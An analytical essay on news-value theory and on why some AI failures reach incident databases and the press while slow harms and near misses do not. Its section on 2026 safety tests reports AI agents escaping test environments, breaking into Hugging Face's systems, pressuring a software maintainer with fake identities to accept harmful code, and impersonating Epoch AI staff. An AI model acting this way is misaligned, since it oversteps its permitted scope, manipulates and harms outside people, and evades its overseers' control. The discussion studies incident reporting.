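For *What Is News?* (2001), Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill, two British academics who had worked in journalism, read the most prominent story on each news page of *The Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Daily Telegraph* during March 1999. They noted which of the twelve factors seemed to be present in each of the 1,276 stories.

| News factor | Share of stories |
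|---|---|
| Unambiguity | 46% |
| Elite people | 46% |
| Frequency | 37% |
| Negativity | 36% |
| Personification | 33% |
| Continuity | 28% |
| Unexpectedness | 22% |
| Cultural proximity | 17% |
| Elite nations | 17% |
| Threshold | 14% |
| Consonance | 9% |
| Composition | 8% |

The counts add up to 3,971, so the average story satisfied only about three factors. Nearly two-thirds of the stories contained nothing that Harcup and O'Neill classed as negative. They had not expected so much good news, which included rescues, recoveries and prizes. On 10 March, *The Sun* led four pages with broadly positive stories and five with negative ones.

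Harcup and O'Neill did not count the stories that satisfied none of the factors, but they said they often asked themselves "what is this story doing here?" One page in *The Sun* explained how the government's budget would affect the characters in a television soap opera. Other stories promoted the newspaper's own campaigns or reported trends and speculation rather than events. Harcup and O'Neill concluded that Galtung and Ruge's list appeared to ignore most news, largely because it came from a study of foreign crises.

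Harcup and O'Neill proposed ten news values to replace Galtung and Ruge's factors: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups and the newspaper's own agenda. They left out unambiguity because reporters learn to write clearly about unclear events, and frequency because a journalist can report a single development in a slow process.

Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, tested their own list on 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Bad news appeared in 62% of them, surprise in 49%, entertainment in 47%, the power elite in 30% and good news in 19%. These figures are not good evidence that British news had become much more negative since 1999, because the 2014 sample used different newspapers, categories and pages.

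They also examined 25 of the British news stories shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Entertainment featured in 17 of these and bad news in 14, but the power elite in only 3. The revised list added exclusivity, conflict, audio-visuals, shareability and drama, bringing the total to fifteen.

Longer lists fit more stories but are less informative, because a list that includes both good news and bad news can accommodate almost anything. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledged that researchers cannot learn from published stories what editors rejected, and they presented their list as a tool for further research. Caple and Bednarek (2013), in *Delving into the Discourse*, compared the many lists that followed Galtung and Ruge's and found that they overlapped considerably despite their different labels. Eleven sets of researchers described prominence in almost identical terms. The lists also mixed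 features of events with matters such as brevity, clear writing and business conditions.

### Weights that differ between outlets

German researchers kept most of the factors but changed how they measured them. In a 1976 book on the German press, radio and television, Winfried Schulz treated each factor as a matter of degree, not as simply present or absent. Michalczyk explains in *Teoria wartości informacji* that, in the tradition Schulz started, an event has more news value the more strongly it shows certain features, and this affects where editors place the story.

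Some of Schulz's results contradict the 1965 model. He found that duration was the most important factor in political news. The longer an event went on, the more firmly it established itself in the media. Negativity and proximity mattered less, and the media reported positive events more often than negative ones. Simple and unambiguous events did well, however. Schulz studied content that the media had already published, so his findings are better evidence about prominence than about selection.

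In 1990, Joachim Friedrich Staab questioned the direction of cause and effect between news factors and story selection. In what he called the causal model, an event's features lead journalists to choose it. In his functional model, journalists also have their own aims. They may choose a story for political reasons and then emphasise its news factors to make the choice look natural.

Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Simone Christine Ehmig responded in 2006 with a two-component theory. The first component is the set of news factors in a story, and the second is the value that journalists at a given outlet attach to each factor. In its simplest form, the theory amounts to a weighted sum:

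newsworthiness for an outlet = sum of (strength of each factor × that outlet's weight for it)

Suppose a factory fire scores 3 for damage and 0 for controversy, while a dispute in parliament scores 1 for damage and 3 for controversy. A tabloid gives damage a weight of 3 and controversy a weight of 1, while a quality newspaper does the reverse. The fire scores 9 at the tabloid and 3 at the quality newspaper, while the dispute scores 6 at the tabloid and 10 at the quality newspaper. The newspapers therefore rank the stories differently even if they agree on all the facts.

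Kepplinger and Ehmig estimated the weights of five factors for national quality newspapers, regional newspapers and tabloids, and used them to predict how newsworthy stories would be. They then measured the stories' newsworthiness in a laboratory, and the results supported the theory. This is a better test than explaining published stories after the fact, because the predictions could have failed. However, a laboratory does not reproduce a newsroom's deadlines or the events that reporters never hear about. Michalczyk lists five factors that research on the theory has found to be important: significance, personalisation, controversy, reach, and damage or failure.

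It is also unclear how much the weights differ. Coders looked for seven factors in 4,968 items of economic news that 11 Dutch outlets published between February and July 2015. In most comparisons, a factor's effect on a story's length or position did not clearly differ between popular and quality outlets. In one of the few exceptions, articles with wider social consequences were about 100 words longer than others in quality newspapers, while the difference in popular newspapers was about 30 words and not statistically significant.

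### Objections to the model

If Staab is right, news factors may be reasons that journalists give after they have chosen a story. Harcup and O'Neill cite the media scholar John Hartley, who noticed that an obscure academic dispute had received heavy coverage in the early 1980s. The reports emphasised personalities, conflict and elite institutions, but these features did not explain why editors had found the dispute newsworthy.

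This objection is convincing when a researcher identifies the factors by reading the finished story, but much weaker when the information comes from other sources. Television producers do not decide how many people a storm kills or when the Olympics begin, so they cannot have invented those facts to justify their coverage. The comparisons with police records and disaster databases therefore support at least part of the causal model, even if journalists also rationalise many of their choices.

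Monika Bednarek and Helen Caple raise a different problem, which is that journalists construct newsworthiness through words and pictures. In British newspapers from 1999, for example, Harcup and O'Neill found clear, simple stories about NATO's bombing of Serbia, although the event itself was ambiguous. The *Daily Mail* presented the new minimum wage as bad news for both employers and employees, when it could as easily have been good news for one or both. Someone who codes that article as negative may be measuring the newspaper's politics.

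Caple and Bednarek consider an event's potential newsworthiness (the material perspective) as well as journalists' judgements (the cognitive perspective) and the text (the discursive perspective). Their argument is a good reason not to treat the wording of articles as evidence of how events were selected, particularly for unambiguity, personification and negativity. But there could still be an earlier stage at which some events attract reporters and others do not. The rewriting is close to what Galtung and Ruge called distortion.

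Rosengren's objection that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove is harder to answer. A researcher can use complementarity to explain away an event that became news with few factors, and composition to explain away an event that was ignored despite having many, since other news may have crowded it out. A researcher who can choose the explanation afterwards will never find a counterexample. Galtung published a rejoinder that addressed each of Rosengren's criticisms.

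Rosengren accepted that parts of the theory could be tested, and some parts have failed. Two of Smith's six hypotheses did not hold up, and Schulz's findings on duration and negativity contradicted the model. A fair test has to specify which factors count, and how to measure and weight them, before anyone looks at the coverage. The two-component theory provides the weights, but researchers could still explain away a bad result by estimating new weights for each outlet. *Introduction to the special issue*, published in 2006 in the same journal as Kepplinger and Ehmig's study, said that a theory able to predict exactly what tomorrow's newspapers would select was "still missing".

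It therefore makes more sense to judge the factors one at a time than to ask whether the model is true.

### Which factors predict selection, and how strongly

Getting into the news is different from getting a lot of attention. Wouters (2013) points out in *From street to screen* that most research on protests records only whether a demonstration received coverage, although some demonstrations get in-depth reports and others get much less.

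Threshold has the best support as a predictor of selection. Larger protests and deadlier disasters are more likely to become news, and the evidence for both comes from lists that include events the media ignored. A much larger study of disasters found a similar pattern in the volume of coverage. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) used 466 news sources from 123 countries to measure how often foreign media mentioned a country in the three days after a disaster there. Across 3,769 disasters, mentions rose by an average of 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.9% after a technological accident, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. The study found no robust increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Mentions rose considerably more after disasters that killed more than 20 people.

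Proximity also predicts selection, but it seems to work mainly in combination with severity. Fetzer and Garg found that the ties between two countries explained about 0.5% of the variation in the size of the increase in coverage. The type, death toll and duration of the disaster explained about 12%, and all of these features together explained about 19%. That is more than the sum of the two separate figures, which suggests that the factors reinforce each other. A storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh had about the same effect on coverage in German media as one that killed 43 in Italy. For Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh had the same effect as 100 in Italy or Mexico.

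About four-fifths of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it must be noise, since foreign media mention a country for many reasons besides a disaster. Even so, no one is likely to predict the coverage of a single event from a short list of its features.

Continuity has reasonable support, because both protests and disasters got more coverage when the media were already covering something similar. Competition from other news clearly matters too, but it is a feature of the day rather than the event. The evidence for unexpectedness is weaker. The figures on causes of death are consistent with it, but they cannot separate the effect of rarity from those of speed or blame. The evidence for frequency has the same problem, and Schulz's finding about long-running political events counts against it.

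The evidence for negativity as a news factor is mixed, though people often take it for granted. In *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues cite a large literature on the idea that news favours negative events, but still describe it as a hypothesis. The disaster studies show that worse events get more coverage, but every event in their baseline is bad, so very good events could attract equal interest. Negativity may also depend on who is involved. Michalczyk describes a comparison of *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Times of Nigeria* by Abdul Ghafoor Chaudhary, who found that news about organisations was mostly positive, while negative news was more often about individuals.

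The numerical evidence on elite people, conflict and personification mainly concerns a story's prominence. In the Dutch economic news, each additional factor multiplied the odds of front-page publication by 1.35, so three more factors made them about two and a half times as high. Conflict multiplied the odds by 2.7 and the presence of elites by 2.1, while negativity made no significant difference to a story's position. Articles with a personal angle were longer, but their odds of reaching the front page were only a tenth as high, perhaps because describing someone's experience takes space without making the story more important. All of these articles had been published, so the results leave open whether the factors help a story get published in the first place.

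## Negativity, severity and near misses

Of the twelve factors, negativity is probably the one most readers have noticed for themselves. Galtung and Ruge's claim about it went little further than the common complaint that the news contains nothing to be happy about, but they also explained it through four of their other factors. They thought bad events are more likely to become news than good ones because they are quicker, clearer, more consonant with what people have in mind and less expected. If they were right, harm itself may matter less to editors than the features that usually come with it.

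### Why bad events might do better

Bad events can happen much faster than good ones, so they can begin and end between two issues of a newspaper. Raising a person takes many years, while an accident can kill one in a moment, and Galtung and Ruge made the same comparison between building a house and losing it in a fire. Some AI failures are similarly sudden. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away, whereas thousands of uneventful trips give reporters no single event to cover. But good news about AI often happens on a particular date too. Galtung and Ruge noted that a positive development needs an inauguration or a climax, and that a "P.R.-minded operator" will provide one. AI companies do this with every product launch, so speed gives AI failures less of an advantage over good news than it gives house fires.

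Bad events are also supposed to be clearer, because people agree that a death is bad but may disagree about whether a new factory is good. With AI, the system's part in the harm is often unclear, even when the harm itself is obvious. Atherton lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026, and most of the titles contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or a similar word. One concerns a fatal crash into a Texas home. The driver reportedly said that Tesla's driver-assistance mode was on, but it takes an investigation to establish what the software did.

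According to the argument from consonance, anxious people are receptive to bad news because it matches how they already feel. Galtung and Ruge liked this explanation because it could turn out to be false. If it is right, news unrelated to a crisis should also become more negative during the crisis. If people wanted relief instead, that news should become more cheerful. Some people are certainly anxious about AI already. On 4 and 5 December 2026, the OECD's incident monitor listed warnings from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, from Bill Gates and from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic who spoke of human extinction. That makes the explanation plausible for AI, but testing it would require checking whether other AI coverage becomes more negative after a frightening failure.

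Finally, bad events may be less expected than good ones, though Galtung and Ruge thought this held only where people regard progress as normal. Where decline is normal, good news should be more surprising, as when the press reports every slight improvement in a dying leader's health. The idea that bad events are unexpected fits AI systems that people trust, such as a navigation tool in an operating theatre. It fits chatbots less well, because people are used to their mistakes.

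The same reasoning suggests that coverage should be most negative where people are most confident of progress. Chinese coverage is only weak evidence against this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and optimism about AI and almost nothing about risk, but state control could easily explain that. The finding also fits Galtung and Ruge's view that negativity depends on culture.

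### Whether audiences want bad news

Editors might also favour bad news because audiences pay more attention to it. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) tested this in 17 countries for *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*. They showed 1,156 people seven BBC television reports in random order while sensors recorded their pulse and the sweat on their fingers. On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative reports, but reactions varied widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019), about two in five participants showed no bias towards negative news or reacted more to positive news. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* adds that the bias was not statistically significant in every country.

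Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, measured whether people chose to read a story, rather than how strongly they reacted to it physically. They used experiments that the American website Upworthy had run on its readers between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. The analysis covered 12,448 of these experiments, with about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks.

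In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, or 139 clicks for every 10,000 times a headline was shown, so one more negative word would raise that to about 142 clicks. Among negative emotions, sad words raised the click rate, the result for angry words was inconclusive, and words associated with fear lowered it slightly. The result for fear is some evidence against the idea that stories about AI attract readers just by being frightening.

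The Upworthy Research Archive team later found problems with the randomisation in 22% of the tests. They worked with the researchers behind six published studies and concluded that the problems did not materially affect any earlier findings. A bigger limitation here is that all the headlines in a test belonged to one story. The experiments therefore measure the effect of describing the same event more negatively, which is closer to what Galtung and Ruge called distortion than to selection.

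Upworthy may also have been unusual. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines more than 150,000 headline experiments on 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative wording, though the effect varied widely between platforms. Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest this is because readers who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation, while those who wanted entertainment sometimes found it appealing.

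Studies of social media disagree as well. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites, and reports that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to the negative ones. But *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), which covers 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, estimates that only 12.6% were negative, and that these got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than the rest. Negativity made no overall difference to how often people shared a post. The first study counted links to articles shared on social media, while the second counted responses to posts that news organisations had chosen to publish there.

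People seem to pay slightly more attention to bad news on average, but the effect on what they read is small and depends on the audience. A 2% gain in clicks is unlikely to explain why one AI failure becomes public and another does not.

### A database made up of bad news

A simpler reason why negativity cannot explain which failures enter an incident database is that the AIID's editors accept only events of alleged harm or near harm. All 148 incidents in Atherton's list are therefore negative, so negativity cannot account for the differences between them.

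Suppose that 1,000 AI failures occur in a year and journalists cover 10% of each kind. A database of reported failures will gain 100 entries. If journalists become much keener on bad news in general and cover 30% of each kind, the database will gain 300 entries, but the proportions of crashes, scams and wrongful arrests will stay the same. Those proportions will change only if journalists prefer some failures to others for a reason besides their being bad news.

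The OECD's monitor is a partial exception because it also lists hazards. Of the 17 entries at the top of its list on 5 December 2026, the software had labelled 11 as hazards. They included Tesla's aim of offering autonomous driving worldwide by 2027 and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. Neither had harmed anyone, and many readers would call both good news. Entries in the AIM therefore range from actual to possible harm, and vary more in negativity than those in the AIID. But the monitor's software has a separate category for "Beneficial Use", so its list of incidents and hazards still leaves out most of what goes well.

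Negativity can still help explain how much AI news is about failures. If journalists strongly preferred failures, one might expect failures to dominate the coverage.

Piper and Pearman's comparison of 12 news organisations is the clearest evidence against the idea that the press treats AI as an especially rich source of bad news. In North America, as in China, India and the Middle East, articles about AI were less often negative than other articles. The other articles were not a random sample of the news, though. They came from the same search for "AI" and either mentioned it in passing or matched by accident, as "Air India" did. Within North American coverage, politics was the most negative area, while articles that mentioned healthcare, retail or finance were generally more positive.

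Piper and Pearman also looked at the moral that each article about AI implied. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to imply a cautionary one. Adjusting for how negative the articles were reduced the gap to 5 points. About two-thirds of the gap was therefore associated with a generally more negative tone, which North American articles on other subjects shared.

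Other content analyses found coverage that was wary but not mostly about harm. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers wrote cautiously about AI and emphasised everyday uses over speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an analysis of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. The newspapers presented AI as unavoidable but uncertain in its effects, and those in all three countries compared it to dangers such as nuclear weapons.

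The OECD states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which also suggests that newsrooms have not become more interested in AI failures. If they had, the share would probably have risen, unless failures had become rarer relative to other AI events.

Journalists may still strongly prefer bad news. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one use of AI in 10,000 goes wrong, and that a third of AI articles are about failures and the rest about successes. The ratio of failures to successes is then 1 to 9,999 in the world and 1 to 2 in the news, so journalists favour failures by a factor of about 5,000. The tone of coverage can therefore show that failures do not dominate AI news, but not how much journalists favour them. Measuring that would also require knowing how often AI works, and successful uses are even harder to count than failures.

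### Severity

The severity of harm does vary within the AIID. Atherton's list includes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. It also includes a system that skipped and misread graduates' names at an Arizona college, and a Canadian politician who read out instructions that a chatbot had left in his speech. A failure therefore doesn't have to be severe to enter the record. The milder cases are newsworthy in other ways, being easy to understand and rather funny, as complementarity would predict.

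Severity probably still matters a great deal. AI systems must misread names and leave stray text in documents all the time, so any one of these errors presumably has a tiny chance of reaching the AIID, while a strike on a school presumably has a much higher chance. This argument is weak because nobody has counted the mild errors, but it agrees with Eisensee and Strömberg's finding that deadlier disasters were more likely to get coverage.

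That finding is hard to apply to AI, because most AI incidents involve no deaths. The largest group in Atherton's list is scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems account for 18, and chatbot cases involving self-harm, violence or dangerous advice account for 11. There is no obvious way to rank a stolen pension against a faked election video, so a researcher estimating the effect of severity would have to choose a scale before looking at the coverage.

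The number of reports the AI Incident Database lists for a failure gives a rough idea of how much attention it got once it was public. The database has 16 reports on a case from July 2026, in which an Anthropic research model reportedly broke into a real company's application during a security test. It has 6 on a case from October in which AI agents tried to attack a research organisation's website, and 4 on a British test in which agents targeted real people without causing any known harm. The order fits the idea that worse outcomes get more coverage, but three cases prove very little, and they also differ in age, in the fame of those involved and in how thoroughly editors have looked for articles.

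Severity can also keep a failure out of the news. The worse a failure is, the more an editor will want the story, but the more the company responsible has to lose by disclosing it. If severity doubles the chance that a journalist takes an interest and halves the chance that anyone tells a journalist, the two effects cancel out. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluator METR, draws mostly on what companies have published, and it warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies chose not to report or did not notice.

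### When nothing bad happened: safety tests in 2026

Near misses are a good test of how much negativity matters, because they lack a negative outcome. If harm were essential to news, they would hardly ever become public. Several did in 2026, most of them from tests of what AI agents could do in cyberattacks.

The clearest case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, which was common practice in such tests. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project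 and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

The institute found no resulting harm in the outside world, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. This case meets Atherton and McGregor's test for a near miss that counts as an incident, because someone outside the system, a volunteer maintainer, stopped it. The agent would have behaved the same way if the maintainer had been tired or trusting that day, so a record limited to actual harm would include or exclude the case depending on how alert one volunteer was.

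The institute's own security monitoring, not a journalist, uncovered the incident. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute then informed the affected parties and published its account. Trade press coverage followed, including *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), which appeared on 6 August.

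The best-known case of the summer was more than a near miss. In July 2026, during a test of their abilities, OpenAI models broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (AIID Incident 1604). Hugging Face first reported a security incident, and OpenAI said the following week, on 21 July, that its own models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

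Some damage had therefore occurred, but coverage focused on how strange the event was. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", and Fatimah (2026) repeated the word in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, written for the German broadcaster DW. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report a few days later, a writer for Fortune compared reading it to reading a science fiction novel. The event was unexpected because nobody had seen such a thing happen, and it had consonance because many people had seen it in films.

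Trajectory Labs, an AI safety testing firm, was responsible for a similar case in October 2026. According to the AI Incident Database (Incident 1828), agents in the firm's tests had an impossible task. They tried to attack the website of Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, and impersonated members of its staff. As with Hugging Face, the target made the case public.

By October, continuity also favoured such a story. The AIID's numbering offers slight evidence of this. Incident 1613, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a security weakness on public websites during a test, dates from April 2026 but has a higher number than the July break-in at Hugging Face. The editors therefore probably added it only after the break-in had drawn attention to the subject. Atherton warns, though, that the order of entries partly reflects what the editors happened to be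 researching.

The developers' fame must have helped too, but these cases cannot show how much, because most of them combined a famous company with surprise, a familiar fear and an ongoing news story. Any one of these four could have made up for the lack of serious harm. Still, they are evidence that a failure can become news without hurting anyone, if somebody who knows about it decides to publish.

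That condition is demanding. Hugging Face and Epoch AI could publish because they were the targets and noticed. The AISI exists to find this kind of behaviour, so disclosing it is close to its purpose, even when its own precautions were at fault. Most near misses have no outside target who could report them. After finding four incidents in its own security tests, Anthropic searched its records for others and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Only Anthropic could have done that search, and if it had found a fifth case and not disclosed it, the public would have had no way of knowing.

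Near misses on the street are different because strangers can see them. Atherton's list includes a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, and a Waymo in Phoenix that reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks, where its passenger got out.

### How aviation collects near misses

Aviation records near misses without relying on the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems that collect extensive data on both accidents and near misses, which investigators use to review individual cases and look for patterns. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report a mistake in confidence, and NASA removes their names before releasing anything. The regulator generally waives penalties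 for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

A pilot who misheard an altitude and came too close to another aircraft has a reason to report it, even if nobody was hurt, nobody famous was involved and nothing surprising happened. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot be used to measure how often such mistakes happen. But a dull near miss is about as likely to enter the reporting system as an exciting one, unlike in a database that relies on the press.

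AI has little like this. METR's list includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in February and March 2026, and 24 from material Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. Some laws now require companies to report the most serious events, but they do not protect a company that voluntarily reports a minor one. In December 2026, according to the OECD's monitor, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic after both had reported that their agents escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. The investigations may well be justified, but they also give companies a reason not to disclose near misses they find in their own records.

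## Sudden events, slow harms and runs of similar stories

Three of Galtung and Ruge's factors concern time. Frequency is about how long an event takes to unfold, unexpectedness is about whether it is rare or unpredicted, and continuity is about whether the subject is already in the news. The common complaint that the press prefers "sudden" AI failures combines frequency and unexpectedness. This makes the complaint hard to test, because many failures are quick but unsurprising.

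### Quick failures and surprising ones

Combining the two factors gives four kinds of failure.

| | Common or expected | Rare or unpredicted |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | A robotaxi scrapes a parked car | AI agents leave a safety test and break into a real company |
| Slow | Pupils come to rely on a chatbot for their homework | A government learns that its fraud checks have ruined innocent families for years |

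Frequency makes events in the top row more likely to become news, and unexpectedness does the same for those in the right-hand column. People who complain about sudden news tend to compare cases like the break-in and the homework. These differ in both frequency and unexpectedness, so the comparison cannot show which factor matters.

Suddenness alone does not seem to make an event much more likely to be reported in the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AIID with the crash reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles must send to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the companies reported up to 22 crashes in a month, while the database never gained more than 4 autonomous-vehicle incidents in a month. A crash is over in seconds, so nearly all of these events were quick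 enough for a newspaper to cover, but most were presumably too minor and too ordinary to make the news.

Unexpectedness also combines two ideas, rarity and unpredictability. The first trial of an AI company over a user's death would be rare, but everyone would know the date months in advance. There is some evidence that unpredictability reduces coverage. *In the Spotlight*, by Hellmeier, Weidmann and Rød, cites a 1999 study by Oliver and Myers, which found that protests got more attention if journalists could anticipate them. If the same is true of AI, it is rarity that helps a failure get into the news, and a scheduled hearing may get more coverage than an accident at night.

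The effect of frequency also depends on the medium. Galtung and Ruge had daily newspapers in mind, but a website can publish at any hour, and an investigative team can spend a year on one story. Frequency should therefore matter less for investigations and documentaries than for daily news.

A failure may also happen quickly but take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in Oklahoma almost five years before the ACLU made her case public. Other failures are visible at once. Abraham and colleagues found that since 2021 the median delay in reporting a deepfake incident in the AIID has been one day, which makes sense because the harm often consists of publishing something.

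### How a slow harm gets a date

Journalists can report a slow harm once a related event happens on a particular day. A regulator may take action, as the US Federal Trade Commission did against Amazon in 2023 for keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked the company to delete them. A campaign group may publish an investigation, as Amnesty International did the same year on TikTok's promotion of suicide content to vulnerable teenagers. Lawsuits, leaks, audits and arrests also give journalists an event to report. In Galtung and Ruge's example, the event is the inauguration of a dam, which lets a newspaper report years of building on one day.

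Only some slow harms can become public through a lawsuit or a leak. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows about the harm and can pay a lawyer, and a law that covers it. A leak needs an insider with a document. The unfair credit-scoring model that Mengesha and colleagues imagined would probably have none of these. The slow harms on record are therefore likely to be those that courts, regulators and insiders could act on, which may not be the largest.

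### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The delay can last for years. In the Netherlands, parents received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority could demand all of it back over a small error. Between 2005 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also scored applications with a risk-classification model whose inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

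| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The tax authority begins using the risk model |
| 2014 | It stops the benefits of more than 200 families who use one childminding agency in Eindhoven |
| August 2017 | The national ombudsman publishes a critical report on the Eindhoven case |
| September 2018 | The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws bring the affair to wide attention |
| December 2019 | The junior finance minister responsible resigns |
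| July 2020 | The data protection authority finds the use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory |
| January 2021 | The whole cabinet resigns |
| October 2021 | Amnesty International publishes a report on the risk model |

About four years passed between the Eindhoven decision and wide coverage. The frequency factor seems to predict this delay, but the details fit less well.

The ombudsman's report was an official event with a date, but the affair still took another year to become widely known, so a dated climax is evidently not enough. The press can also create the climax itself. The affair became news in September 2018 because reporters published the findings of their investigation, although nothing decisive happened to the families that month.

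It is also not obvious that the harm was slow in the relevant sense. A letter demanding €20,000 arrives on a single day, which fits a newspaper's publication cycle, and only the pattern took years to appear. The individual cases more likely stayed out of the news because of two other factors, threshold and unambiguity. One family's dispute with the tax office is a small story, and it was ambiguous because the authority described the parents as fraudsters.

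The algorithm's part in the affair emerged later still. The Eindhoven families had come under suspicion through their childminding agency, not the risk model, so the case that started the scandal was not clearly an AI failure. Nationality data and the model became major subjects only after the affair was famous, so a researcher counting AI incidents in 2018 would have found little to count.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm but became news much sooner. The government took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. In 2016 the government automated the process, and the number of notices rose from about 20,000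 a year to about 20,000 a week. The scheme was national news by the turn of the year. The government did not concede in court that such debts were unlawful until November 2019, almost three years later.

Robodebt is therefore evidence that slow harms can become public without a lawsuit. The obvious difference from the Dutch case is the pace, since thousands of Australians received similar letters in the same weeks and could compare them online. Two cases cannot establish much, but they suggest that a harm to many people can become public quickly if it reaches them at about the same time.

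### Databases that expect a single event

Some incident databases include suddenness in their definition of an incident. One is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a public collection. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, quote its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public". By this definition, a failure that nobody publicises doesn't count as an incident.

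Li and colleagues collected 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID. They warn that harms without a single triggering event, such as the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, are unlikely to surface in either database. An incident may still be a symptom of a slower harm. A system that reproduces an artist's copyrighted work today might be part of a process that makes artists' work less valuable over decades, but the database entry covers only the copyright violation.

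The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines incidents in a way that leaves more room for slow harms. An incident can also be a circumstance, which doesn't have to happen on a particular day. But the monitor finds its incidents in news articles, so it only includes circumstances that the news has covered. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which should bring in more of the slow harms that reach a court or an authority.

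Giving each incident one date causes a further problem. The Dutch affair could reasonably go under 2013, 2014, 2018 or 2021, depending on whether the date marks the model, the harm, the coverage or the political consequences. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects 1,000 people a year from 2021 to 2025 and a court rules against its owner in 2026, editors might create one entry and date it by the ruling. The record would then show no incidents for five years and one in 2026, when the tool may no longer be in use. Five faked videos of politicians in a single week could produce five entries, so slow harms can look rare even in a database that includes all of them.

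### Slow harms among 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the most detailed figures on this. Its 1,331 incidents come from three databases: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. Only one record, from the AIAAIC Repository, gives a range of years for its incident. All the others have a single date or year, although many of the harms must have taken much longer than a day.

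Two researchers coded each incident for the main harm to an individual child. Sexualised depictions were the most common, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns against concluding from this ranking that sexualised images are a bigger problem than dependency on AI systems. Dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems build up in private and rarely produce an event that anyone can report, so they are "likely under-counted".

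The argument is plausible, but the study does not measure the undercount. It counts incidents that someone had already reported and has no independent list of children who became dependent on AI systems. Mengesha and colleagues similarly state, relying on earlier literature, that news-based databases favour acute, dramatic events over chronic, diffuse ones.

Some of the study's numbers support the argument. The coders assigned no incident the code for desensitisation or for the erosion of trust in public information, both harms that could hardly happen in a day. However, they could record only one individual harm and one population-level harm per incident, so where a slow harm was present they may have recorded a more obvious one instead. The death of a 14-year-old after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, for example, counts as a loss of life.

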